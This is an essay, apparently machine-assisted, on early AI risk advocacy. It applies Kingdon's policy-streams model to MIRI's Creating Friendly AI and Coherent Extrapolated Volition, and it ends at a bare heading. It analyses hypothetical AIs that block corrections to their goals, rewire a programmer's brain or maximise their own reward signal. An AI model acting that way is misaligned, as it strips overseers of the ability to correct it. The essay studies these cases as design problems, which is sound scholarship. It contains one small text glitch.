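# Research agendas instead of policy proposals in early AI risk advocacy

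## Kingdon's model and what counts as a ready solution

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade people with money, expertise or public authority that advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a vast scale, and that they should act before it exists. A few scientists, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, had voiced this worry by the 1960s, but organised advocacy began only in 2000. Unlike most campaigners, the early advocates wrote theories of how to design a safe machine and lists of unsolved research problems. They rarely asked a government to do anything, and some argued that governments should leave the field alone.

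Their main base was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded in the United States in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. ("The singularity" was a name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee.) It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. The institute was small and relied on private donations. Its founders meant it to build an advanced AI, not to campaign. Yudkowsky soon began to ask how such an AI could go wrong, and *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was his first long work on the question. Because the founders expected to build the AI themselves, they had little reason to draft a law about it, which partly explains what the institute wrote in its first years.

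In his well-known book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984, updated edition 2013), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that people who press a problem on decision makers without a worked-out remedy mostly miss their chance.

### Three streams and a window

Kingdon treated noticing a problem, working out remedies and choosing one as separate streams of activity that can happen in any order (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). He was arguing against the view that they happen in sequence, with an official noticing a problem, the civil service working out the possible remedies, and the official picking the best.

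The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials might worry about, of which there are always far too many. According to Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, a condition usually gets noticed when a statistic worsens, a disaster strikes, or reports show that an existing programme is failing. Somebody still has to persuade officials that the condition is a problem for government to solve. Later writers call that person a problem broker, who may or may not also have a remedy to promote.

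In the policy stream, specialists (researchers, legislative staff, budget analysts, academics and people from interest groups) keep proposing and amending remedies whether or not anyone in power is listening. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from organised interests and what Kingdon called the national mood. It determines whether the people in office have a motive to act.

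A policy window is the short period in which someone can join all three streams. Herweg and her co-authors add that a window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream, but never in the policy stream. A crisis or an election can open one, but an advocate's proposal can't, however good it is. Its merits count only after something else has drawn officials' attention.

The policy entrepreneur does the joining. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define this person as someone who invests considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave. He thought they did not control events and needed luck, among other things.

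Kingdon took the idea of separate streams from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen developed with universities in mind and published in 1972. They described an organisation as a bin into which people throw problems, solutions and occasions for choosing, and where a decision depends a good deal on what is in the bin at the time. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon lists the model's four streams as problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. He later merged the last two into politics, according to Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026). Kingdon also kept a rather cynical observation from the same passage, that people often produce solutions for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or enlarging a department, and only afterwards look for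 a problem that the solution might fit.

### Why the solution has to exist first

The three streams move at different speeds. Attention shifts from one issue to another within weeks, while a solution that would seriously change policy takes years, sometimes decades, to develop. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's conclusion that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch."

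Specialists spend the years beforehand on what Kingdon calls softening up. They float an idea over lunch or in a paper. Someone drafts a bill that has no hope of passing, others object, and the drafter amends it and tries again. The proposal usually becomes cheaper and less ambitious along the way. The audience changes too, as people who first found the idea absurd hear it repeatedly and come to object only to its cost. Successful policy entrepreneurs therefore finish the solution first, then wait for a problem they can attach it to.

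Kingdon thought that lacking a solution can hurt a group even before a window opens, because officials do not like to dwell on problems that nobody can solve. As Cairney and Zahariadis put it, attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. A group with a frightening problem and no solution can therefore find it harder to get a hearing in the years before a window opens, and it has nothing to offer when one does. If the model applies to AI risk at all, the difficulty in getting a hearing is the effect to look for in the years before 2013. The model alone cannot show whether the lack of a solution actually caused such difficulty.

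Cairney collects several exceptions to the rule that solutions must come early. Governments sometimes import a solution that has already been softened up in another country, which saves them most of the wait. An advocate who meets resistance in one institution can take the idea to another that is less committed to existing policy. In a Chinese case that he cites, advocates put forward a proposal that the bureaucracy had no routine way of carrying out, and that difficulty drew high-level attention to it. British ministers enthusiastically adopted a policy of "prevention", meaning public services that step in before things go wrong, but in a form too vague for anyone to carry out.

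That last case shows that a government can adopt something that was never ready. It can adopt a slogan while a policy window is open, even if civil servants can't work out from the slogan what to do. Anyone judging whether an advocacy group "had a solution" therefore has to decide whether that means a proposal a government could adopt or one that someone could carry out. Theрsecond standard is stricter and more useful for deciding whether a proposal was ready.

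### Which ideas survive

Kingdon compared the policy stream to the primeval soup in which life began. Ideas drift about in it and collide, most of them vanish, and the survivors tend to share certain features. Cairney and Zahariadis give five criteria from the 1984 edition:

- technical feasibility, or whether the thing would work if somebody tried it;
- fit with the values of the specialists in the field;
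- a tolerable cost;
- acceptance by the public, or by the part of it that matters for the issue;
- a reasonable chance that elected decision makers will be receptive.

Herweg and colleagues list only four criteria. They keep feasibility, cost and values, but replace Kingdon's separate criteria for the public and the politicians with one, the likelihood of a majority in the politics stream. The difference matters little, because on either list two criteria concern the proposal itself (whether it would work and what it would cost) and the rest concern how other people react to it.

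Those reactions are hard to recover twenty years later for ideas that few officials ever heard of. But a proposal needs a certain minimum of content before anyone can react to it, and the criteria indicate what that content is. Elected decision makers can be receptive only if the proposal identifies someone with the power to carry it out. Specialists and the public can approve or object only if they know what that person or body would do. The proposal also has to state its cost. Finally, a claim that it would work is empty unless there is a way to tell afterwards whether it did. A ready solution is therefore a proposal whose author can answer four questions: who acts, what they do, what it costs, and how success is checked.

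The four questions set a minimum. Passing them means only that a decision maker would have had something definite to accept or refuse. A plan to move every coastal city ten miles inland could answer all four in detail and still fail on cost, values and public support.

### Three kinds of offer

Suppose a group of engineers believes that a type of steel cable used in 400 bridges corrodes from the inside, where inspectors cannot see it. No bridge has fallen yet. The engineers could go to the public with any of three documents.

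A policy proposal is a request that a government or other authority take a stated action. A research agenda is a list of open problems for researchers, with reasons for working on them. A fundable proposal is a plan that a donor or agency could pay for, with a budget, people and outputs.

| | Policy proposal | Research agenda | Fundable proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The transport ministry | Any metallurgist who takes an interest | Two named metallurgists at one laboratory |
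| What they do | Order the owners of all 400 bridges to test their cables within three years | Find out why the corrosion starts, how fast it spreads, and whether an instrument could detect it from outside | Cut open 20 cables from demolished bridges and measure the strength they have lost |
| What it costs | €40,000 a bridge, €16 million in all, which the owners pay | Not stated | €300,000 over two years |
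| How success is checked | Share of bridges tested by the deadline | Other specialists judge the answers as they arrive | A published table of 20 measurements |

The research agenda has the weakest answers and would be almost useless to a minister, but it may be the most honest of the three. If no instrument can detect the corrosion from outside, the ministry's order won't work, and engineers who pressed for it anyway would be proposing a remedy that fails Kingdon's first criterion. A group that doesn't know what would work has good reason to say so and to list what it needs to find out.

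Even without a working test, the engineers could ask the ministry to lower the weight limit on the 400 bridges, keep a register of them, or pay the €300,000 itself. None of these requires anyone to understand the corrosion. Not knowing how to solve a problem rules out only some policy proposals, so it cannot by itself explain why a group asked a government for nothing.

The categories also overlap. If the engineers send the laboratory plan to the ministry, it becomes a policy proposal as well as a fundable one. A research agenda becomes a fundable proposal once someone attaches names, a budget and a date to one of its items. This may take an afternoon or be impossible, depending on how well the agenda defines the problem. A policy proposal can also be far from ready, as with "The ministry should tighten bridge safety", which identifies an actor and almost nothing else.

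Readiness also depends on the audience. A metallurgist who reads the agenda and sees a problem she could start on this week has most of what she needs, because she would do the work herself, it would take up only her own time, and her colleagues would check the result. A precise enough research agenda is therefore close to a ready solution for her, though it could never be close to one for the minister.

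### How far the model stretches

Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, point out that Kingdon based his model on a narrow set of cases. He studied only the United States, at the federal level, from the end of the Second World War to the 1980s, and mainly two fields of policy, health and transport. Researchers have since applied the model in at least 65 countries, but often without much care. Cairney and Jones blame a low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study. They examined 41 applications, most of them from a list that a leading scholar of the model had picked to show the literature at its best, and found few with any theoretical sophistication. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the model, of which only 334 were described in their abstracts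 as applying or testing it.

The window metaphor is easy to use loosely, because after the fact any success can be explained by an open window and nearly any failure by a shut one. Signé reports the standing complaint that it is unclear whether the framework yields testable hypotheses or only a vocabulary for description. The four questions offer some protection, since they can be applied to a document written in 2001 or 2004 without knowing what became of it. However, they test only the state of the policy stream, so whether a window was ever open needs separate evidence.

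Signé also notes that Kingdon limited himself to agenda setting, and that many issues reach a government's agenda but go no further. Scholars have responded by splitting the process into two stages. The streams join once to bring a proposal onto the agenda and again to get it adopted, so advocates can get a proposal onto the agenda without getting it adopted.

Policy entrepreneurs can also have much more influence in smaller settings than in Washington, where Kingdon's entrepreneurs worked. Cairney cites a Canadian municipality where a single entrepreneur influenced all three streams and secured $100,000 for emergency management. A foundation with a few programme officers, or a research field whose leading figures all know one another, is closer in scale to that municipality than to Congress.

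Applying Kingdon's model to donors and AI researchers extends it, because neither group passes laws or faces voters, so the politics stream has no exact counterpart among them. But both groups fit the older idea from the garbage can model that people with little time choose among options others have already prepared.

Success here means uptake, which is action on AI risk by donors, AI researchers or governments. Donors act by paying for work on the problem, researchers by spending working time on it, and governments by taking an official step, such as commissioning a study, funding research or making a rule. Press coverage, well-attended lectures and ministers' expressions of concern do not count, although each may precede uptake. The three kinds of uptake can occur years apart, and a document that moved one audience may have had no effect on the other two.

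## Creating Friendly AI and its case against regulation, 2001

In September 2000 Yudkowsky stopped work on a paper about how to build an AI to write a short companion piece about how to make one benevolent. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, a mailing list post from April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) said that the companion had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as the paper it had interrupted. Only 34 of the companion's 740 kilobytes dealt with policy.

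The Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans without harming them, even once the systems far exceed human intelligence. He had in mind a seed AI, a program able to rewrite its own code, which might pass very quickly from roughly human ability to something much greater, a leap he called a hard takeoff. He did not rely on confinement to control such an AI, and he rejected designs that would work only while it was ignorant or misinformed. He proposed instead to design its goals so that it would want its makers to correct it.

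A later summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, describes *Creating Friendly AI* as a theory of goal systems. The work mostly leaves aside how to make a machine intelligent and exactly which goals to give it.

### Goals as evidence

Suppose an AI has three top-level goals, or supergoals, and its programmers decide that the third was a mistake. The AI predicts that if it blocks the change, its future self will pursue all three goals, which satisfies all three of its current goals. If it allows the change, its future self will pursue only two. An AI that judges the future by its present goals will therefore block the change, even without malice or fear of death.

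To avoid this, Yudkowsky proposed what he called external reference semantics. The AI treats its stated goals as its best description so far of something outside itself, and it believes that the programmers know more about that thing than it does. In his analogy, an AI can change its concept of the sky from blue to green, but the sky stays blue. Similarly, editing its description of Friendliness does not change what is Friendly.

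Yudkowsky treats a programmer's statement as evidence and calculates how much it changes the AI's confidence. His example uses 100,000 possible worlds in which the AI is considering some action X. X is Friendly in 90,000 of them, so the AI starts out 90% confident that it is. In those worlds, the programmer calls X Friendly in 72,000, mistakenly calls it unFriendly in 9, and says nothing in 17,991. In the other 10,000 worlds, where X is unFriendly, she says so in 9,000, mistakenly calls it Friendly in 100, and says nothing in 900. If she calls X Friendly, only 72,100 worlds remain possible, X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, and the AI's confidence rises to 99.86%. If she calls X unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.90% confident that it is unFriendly. If she says nothing, the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises to 95.24%, because she is more likely to speak up when an action is unFriendly.

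The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a planned future has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the future has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Usually the doubt about the description affects every option equally, so it doesn't change the choice. It matters when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would lose the chance to learn where the description is wrong.

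The scheme fails if the AI confuses the target with a signal. In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he objects, the AI concludes that its real goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain. Attaching "probabilities" to the goals doesn't help if those numbers are just weights that some event can raise or lower.

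### Correcting the programmers as well

External reference semantics does not explain where the programmers got their own ideas of what is Friendly, and some of those ideas will be wrong. Yudkowsky added shaper/anchor semantics to deal with this. A shaper is anything that produces or modifies a moral judgement, such as the principle of moral equality or the deeper habit of demanding a reason before treating one person differently from another. The AI learns the shapers along with the judgements.

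Early on, *Creating Friendly AI* illustrates why this would help with an imaginary planet whose inhabitants fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side causes them. Suppose a programmer from the left-hand party tells an AI that cars ought to keep left. If the AI has learned only her verdict, it will send them left, but if it has also learned her reason, it can check the accident figures, discover that she was mistaken, and send them right.

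An anchor covers cases where the programmer cannot fully state her reasons. She marks an action as bad and adds that she isn't sure why, and the AI tries to find out, mainly by questioning her. If a reason she gave turns out to be false, the AI does not automatically drop the judgement, because there may be a good reason that nobody has yet put into words.

Causal validity semantics extends this treatment to the AI's own code and design. The AI regards itself as the result of a chain of causes that began with its makers' intentions, and it tries to correct whatever went wrong along the way. Yudkowsky compares this to correcting a typing error. Someone typing "friendly" who sees "frq" on the screen deletes the q because they never meant to type it. The AI would treat a bug in its code or a badly conceived goal system as the same sort of error. Ideally, the programmers could even tell the AI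 that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, and it would rewrite itself accordingly.

This part of the theory is the most ambitious and the least finished. If an AI's goals are only as valid as whatever caused them, the chain of causes has to start somewhere, and Yudkowsky admitted he was "slightly shaky" about where. He thought an AI built this way could handle any moral problem a human could, but he called this conclusion very tentative. He proposed to determine what Friendliness contains by superimposing the moral dispositions of all humans. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each centres on a different person, while altruistic ones would add up. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition to serve this purpose instead.

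### Advice to other AI projects

The institute released the shorter *Guidelines on Friendly AI* alongside version 1.0 to give its recommendations to people building AI. *What is Friendly AI?*, a brief introduction for newcomers, had already appeared on KurzweilAI.net in May 2001.

*Creating Friendly AI* also advises companies, which Yudkowsky expected to have less time for the subject than a non-profit. He recommended that a company that seriously thought its AI might one day surpass humans add each structural feature one step before the AI needed it. An AI would need external reference semantics once it could resist changes to its goals, and causal validity semantics once it could conceive that its makers were fundamentally wrong. The company should also build the tenth of the moral content that would provide nine tenths of the benefit. Yudkowsky did not think any commercial system of 2001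 threatened humanity, but he wanted companies to be able to add the later features without starting again.

The institute hoped eventually to employ a Friendship Evangelist to help other projects with their goal systems. This person would not work on the institute's own programming, and so could sign the secrecy agreements that companies ask for. Yudkowsky, the institute's only expert on Friendliness, could not sign them because he expected to lead its AI project once coding began.

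In 2001, programmers could follow only part of the advice in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky thought that external reference semantics would fit any existing AI that stored its goals as explicit statements, but that an AI with nothing more would still go wrong in a hard takeoff, except by luck. He placed his hopes in causal validity semantics, which requires an AI that knows about its own source code and how it came to exist. No such AI existed at the time.

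The Guidelines could not close that gap. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that they ignored politics and left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined (Hibbard, 2003, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*; SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). In a reply headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) called the theory "confessedly incomplete". He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to write the same guidelines themselves. If that is true, the Guidelines were of little use to researchers who lacked that understanding.

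### Why waiting would not help

Chapter 6, "Policy Implications", opens with the claim that society can choose between changes but can't stand still. Yudkowsky then argues that Friendly AI should arrive before nanotechnology, which he also considers dangerous. Futurists of the time used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular machines, some of them able to copy themselves. He reasons that a trustworthy AI would help people manage nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help them manage AI.

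Computing power matters more to his case. Nobody knew how much an AI would need, but Yudkowsky assumed that with more of it, less brilliant researchers could build one. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that sinks a little every year towards a row of peaks, the best existing projects. When the line touches the highest peak, someone builds an AI. Making the AI Friendly does not get easier in the same way, because it depends on understanding. Each year of delay therefore adds to the number of people who could build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. Eventually any good hacker could build one, and someone might even do it by accident.

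A careful project therefore must not fall far behind careless ones, and Yudkowsky predicted that it wouldn't. He expected Friendliness to take fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the AI "by at least an order of magnitude". If the rest took 500,000 hours, Friendliness would take at most 50,000, and a rival that skipped it would gain less than it might from better funding or cleverer staff. This was a prediction from his theory, and he had no measurements to support it.

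He also described a case where the estimate would be wrong. Given enough computing power, people could breed AIs by trial and selection instead of designing them. The moral content would then take up most of the programmers' time, and a project that cheated would finish first. He thought humanity might survive such a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

### The case against regulation

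The chapter evaluates three policies and marks each with a plus or minus sign in its heading. Regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology altogether) get a minus, and selective support gets a plus.

Yudkowsky's first objection to regulation was that Congress would probably forbid the features that make an AI correctable. Nearly all the public discussion he knew of was about restraining AIs, often with something like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm humans. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "absolute". He thought people found such rules reassuring because they imagined an AI as a kind of person, with a natural urge to dominate that somebody must restrain. To them, his own design would look full of loopholes, because an AI that suspects its goals may be wrong sounds more dangerous than one whose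 goals nobody can alter. He argued that unalterable goals are what would set an AI against its programmers.

Yudkowsky did not expect a board of eminent scientists to do much better. He argued that a review board helps somewhat if at least one leading project is less competent than the board, but that it also imposes its ideas on all the other projects. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get Friendliness right.

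Yudkowsky also argued that making any one theory official, including his own, would stop it from improving. He expected to revise *Creating Friendly AI* with experience, and he thought that once politics was involved, influence would count for more than argument. He objected on ethical grounds too, saying that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a principle because it fails as soon as a second person says the same thing.

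His most careful argument is about verification. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had published safety guidelines asking that any device able to copy itself encrypt its own blueprint, so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check that fairly easily, and might be able to check, with more trouble, that an AI uses external reference semantics. But Yudkowsky saw no way to establish whether the programmers had fooled themselves when they told the AI what was right, or whether they and the AI still wanted nearly the same things. He compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into cleanly separated parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law whose requirements a court could verify and that also guaranteed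 a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky still wanted projects to face informal pressure from people who understood the theory well enough to judge how a project was doing. Lists of design features, test problems and measures of performance could help these people, but could not replace their judgement.

### The case against relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that "we" must give up certain technologies as too dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" exists. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computing power would keep growing and bring AI within reach of countries outside the ban, then of factions, and eventually of a lone hacker. He added that anyone hoping to turn the whole world away from computers should first try to rid it of nuclear weapons, which have hardly any civilian use.

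Yudkowsky thought bans on other technologies were more workable. Opponents of human cloning or genetically modified food can get most of what they want without stopping every laboratory, because their aim is to keep the technology rare. A ban on AI would aim to prevent anyone from ever building it, so a single gap would be enough for the ban to fail.

Yudkowsky also expected a failed ban to do damage by driving AI projects out of public view, crippling the spread of Friendly AI among academics, and giving the lead to groups that cared less about safety. He had already put numbers on this danger that April, in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Keeping AI at bay*. His correspondent wanted everyone to hold off until they were ready. Yudkowsky (2001) replied with a choice between a certain 20% risk of catastrophe and a gamble with a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk. The gamble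 carries an average risk of 59.4%, about three times as high. He thought Joy would still take it, because Joy regarded a 20% risk and a 60% risk as equally intolerable.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on invented figures. If a slowdown had an even chance of removing the risk, and its failure raised the risk only from 20% to 30%, the overall risk would be 15%, and slowing down would be the better choice. Yudkowsky challenged his opponents to explain why slowing down reduces risk in as much detail as he had explained why it increases risk. That was a fair demand, but his own explanation consisted of reasons to expect a ban to fail. It gave no way to estimate how likely failure was or how much harm it would do.

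### Selective support

The policy marked with a plus sign is to try to speed up the technology one prefers without restricting the others. Yudkowsky describes the institute as already doing this. It had launched its own Friendly AI project, was trying to persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness, and was spreading the paper and its ideas as widely as possible.

The main attraction of selective support is that it can help without a minimum level of political power, which suited an organisation with a single expert. One more donor, or one more research team that takes Friendliness seriously, helps immediately, whereas a regulation achieves nothing until enough legislators vote for it and a ban achieves nothing until almost everyone obeys it.

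Anyone who adopts the strategy has little reason to prepare for a policy window, and Yudkowsky gave further reasons to avoid politics. He thought that if the public turned against AI, the most likely cause would be a panic about technology, and Friendly AI would suffer along with the rest. He also thought public misinformation had a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time. A reader persuaded by this chapter would never have begun what Kingdon called softening up.

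Selective support also has the weakness he criticized in relinquishment, the ban he rejected, because it does nothing to stop people who ignore it. His strategy needs careful projects to win the race, so Friendliness must take little effort to add. If it took half of a project's effort, careless projects would have a long lead, and each new donor to the careful side would only shorten it. The case for the strategy therefore depends heavily on his estimate of a tenth, and in 2001 nobody had built anything that could test it.

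### Which arguments outlast 2001

The objection to Asimov-style rules depends partly on Yudkowsky's theory. The example of the AI with three goals shows that unalterable goals are a bad idea, without relying on shapers or causal validity. But he also made a stronger claim, that a law would suppress the features that make an AI safe, and this is true only if those features work. They also require an AI whose behaviour all follows from explicit goals. Today's large language models get most of their behaviour from training on data, and nobody writes them such a goal system.

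Yudkowsky's trust in the leading researchers depends on people who are good at building AI also being good at making it Friendly. This fits badly with his expectation that growing computing power would push the talent needed to build AI well below the talent needed to make it Friendly. By then, a project might lead the field because it owned the biggest computer. He saw this problem and wrote that safety would then depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory, but he did not reconsider the review board. By his own test, a board does some good when a leading project is less competent than the board's members, which becomes likely in this situation.

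Other arguments in *Creating Friendly AI* depend on the conditions of 2001. There was no dangerous AI to inspect then and very little serious writing on the subject for legislators to read, so it was reasonable to expect a bad law. The argument about a lone hacker in a basement assumes that computing is cheap enough. If the first powerful AIs need machines that only a few companies can afford, as the leading systems have so far, then a government knows whom to watch, at least for some years. Those years are useful only if someone spends them working on safety. Yudkowsky assumed that a ban would cripple that work too, so he never considered pausing AI development while research on Friendliness continued.

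The verification argument has held up best because it depends on neither Yudkowsky's theory nor the conditions of 2001. Any rule about a system's real goals, or about how honestly its makers worked, will tempt people to produce only the outward signs of compliance. But the argument excludes less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky demanded a law that guarantees a Friendly AI, and safety laws rarely guarantee anything. Driving tests, for example, let many bad drivers through, but few people would abolish them for that reason.

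He also considered only two things that a government might do, dictate how people design AI or forbid them to build it. The chapter does not discuss other measures the institute could have asked for, such as a register of large AI projects, a duty to report accidents, or a public grant for research on Friendliness. None of these requires an inspector to examine a machine's motives, and the grant would have been selective support with taxpayers' money.

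### Who acts, what they do, what it costs and how success is checked

The institute's policy position in 2001 was that governments should leave AI alone, but it made no policy proposals. It directed its requests to people building AI and to anyone else who cared about the outcome.

| | Advice to AI projects | Request to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any project that might one day produce an AI more intelligent than humans | "Any other interested parties" |
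| What they do | Add each design feature one step before the AI needs it, and the most useful tenth of the moral content | Support Friendly AI, through independent efforts or through the Singularity Institute |
| What it costs | At most a tenth of the programmer-hours that the rest of the AI takes, as a prediction | Not stated |
| How success is checked | People who understand the theory form a judgement | Not stated |

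The advice to AI projects comes closer to a ready solution. It identifies who should act and estimates the extra work as a ratio, though the ratio isn't based on any measurement. It doesn't adequately explain how to check success, a weakness that follows from Yudkowsky's own argument about verification. If an outsider can't tell whether a project has really made its AI Friendly, a head of research who approved the extra hours may not be able to tell either.

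Creating Friendly AI does not specify whom it means in its request to everyone else, and the only definite action it requests is a donation. According to the preface, gifts to the institute are tax-deductible, but the text has no budget and does not list what a given sum would buy. The closest it comes to a fundable proposal is the Friendship Evangelist, a single post with defined duties. A donor would still have needed to know the salary and which AI projects had agreed to take the advice.

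## Coherent extrapolated volition and the choice of a local strategy, 2004 to 2008

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had explained how an AI might keep accepting correction, but he had only sketched what it should ultimately aim for. He gave a fuller answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and that it should act only where those wishes would agree. He also called the idea, now usually abbreviated CEV, "collective volition", the name its first critics used.

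### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, but says that his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The step from decision to volition is so short here that people take it without noticing. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a superintelligence to run. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. Even so, some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he does not know what either is.

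The AI needs a procedure to get from Fred's mind to his volition, and Yudkowsky calls this procedure a dynamic. It takes in facts about Fred's brain and the world, does "something complicated", and produces a guess at what he would want. The definition of CEV consists of instructions for that step.

"Knew more" covers the diamond example. "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer a simple method after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" is harder, and Yudkowsky explains it with the example of a planned murder. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out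 of Fred's volition.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI should model how people change one another's minds, since opinions don't develop in isolation. Under two further clauses, the AI should leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable and hold back where people's wishes conflict. The final clauses let people's improved selves decide which of their desires should count and whether the procedure should be replaced.

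### Why preventing needs less agreement than steering

Yudkowsky judges a volition by three measures, which he admits are makeshift. Spread is unpredictability, as when your wanting a banana tomorrow may depend on chance. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a volition to you as you are now. Fred would accept the truth about the diamond at once, so that distance is short. He would accept the truth about Steve only after long argument, so that distance is medium. At a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

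These measures determine how much weight a wish carries when the AI looks for agreement among everyone. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if weakness and muddle cut each supporter's weight to a tenth, the 60% would count as only 6%, less than the 10% on the other side.

The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, because steering people into one narrow outcome takes away nearly all their other options, far more than ruling one out does. In the 60% case, the firm minority could block what the majority vaguely wants much more easily than it could impose a project of its own.

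Distance and spread add to the difference between giving people something and protecting what already exists. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far-off future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

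### A program that asks what to run next

Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, a first program that works out which program humanity would like to run afterwards. He did not intend it as a permanent government. Its successor might be another AI, a constitution, or nothing at all.

He defended this modesty by asking what advice an American atheist should give to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. They would refuse to adopt the atheist's values, but they might accept advice to distrust their present opinions and include everyone, and they would want him to follow the same advice in their place. He concluded that he should follow it himself. He therefore refused to write a bill of rights into the first program, and expected that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

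If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, which Yudkowsky called a real possibility. As a safeguard, he proposed letting the programmers, or a "Last Judge" they appointed, look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but not edit the result. He would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts at defining extrapolated volition, because otherwise they could choose the outcome themselves by changing the definition until they liked the result.

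Within two days of writing the essay, he changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement, including the contest between the 60% and the 10%. He decided that they belonged in a world that people might later choose to live in, because in the first program they could make a bad compromise almost impossible to undo. He left the old rules in the text, declared the essay obsolete a few pages later, and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. An outsider who wanted to adopt the proposal would have had trouble telling which version was current.

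### The victory party

Yudkowsky did not think that CEV solved the main problem. He divided Friendly AI into three tasks:

- keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory;
- choosing something good for the AI to do, which he placed midway in difficulty;
- designing a framework in which the goal does not automatically wipe out humanity, which he called the hard part.

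An AI whose goal is to get its users to press a reward button may fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward, and an AI trained to make people smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. The programmers' good intentions would not prevent either outcome.

CEV belongs to the task of choosing something good. Yudkowsky compared arguing about it while the hard part remained unsolved to planning the victory party before there was any prospect of a fight. He wrote the essay because he felt obliged to say what he would do if he succeeded. But he feared that it would absorb his readers because goals are easier to discuss than technical problems, just as anyone can discuss why they want to fly to London but few can explain how a Boeing 747 works.

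Yudkowsky asked people who wanted to learn about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to study the procedure and the science behind it, and to leave aside the question of what humanity would decide. People who wanted to argue about CEV's results on SL4, a mailing list that followers of the Singularity Institute used, had to donate to the institute. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought a month, $200 bought a year, and $1,000 bought the right to argue until the singularity. Earlier donations counted, and anyone could still point out a flaw or discuss the technical side without donating.

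These are the only prices in the essay. A donor could learn from them how much it cost to speculate, but not how the institute would use the money. The rule also discouraged softening up, since people get used to a proposal partly by imagining its results and arguing about them.

### Could anyone build it?

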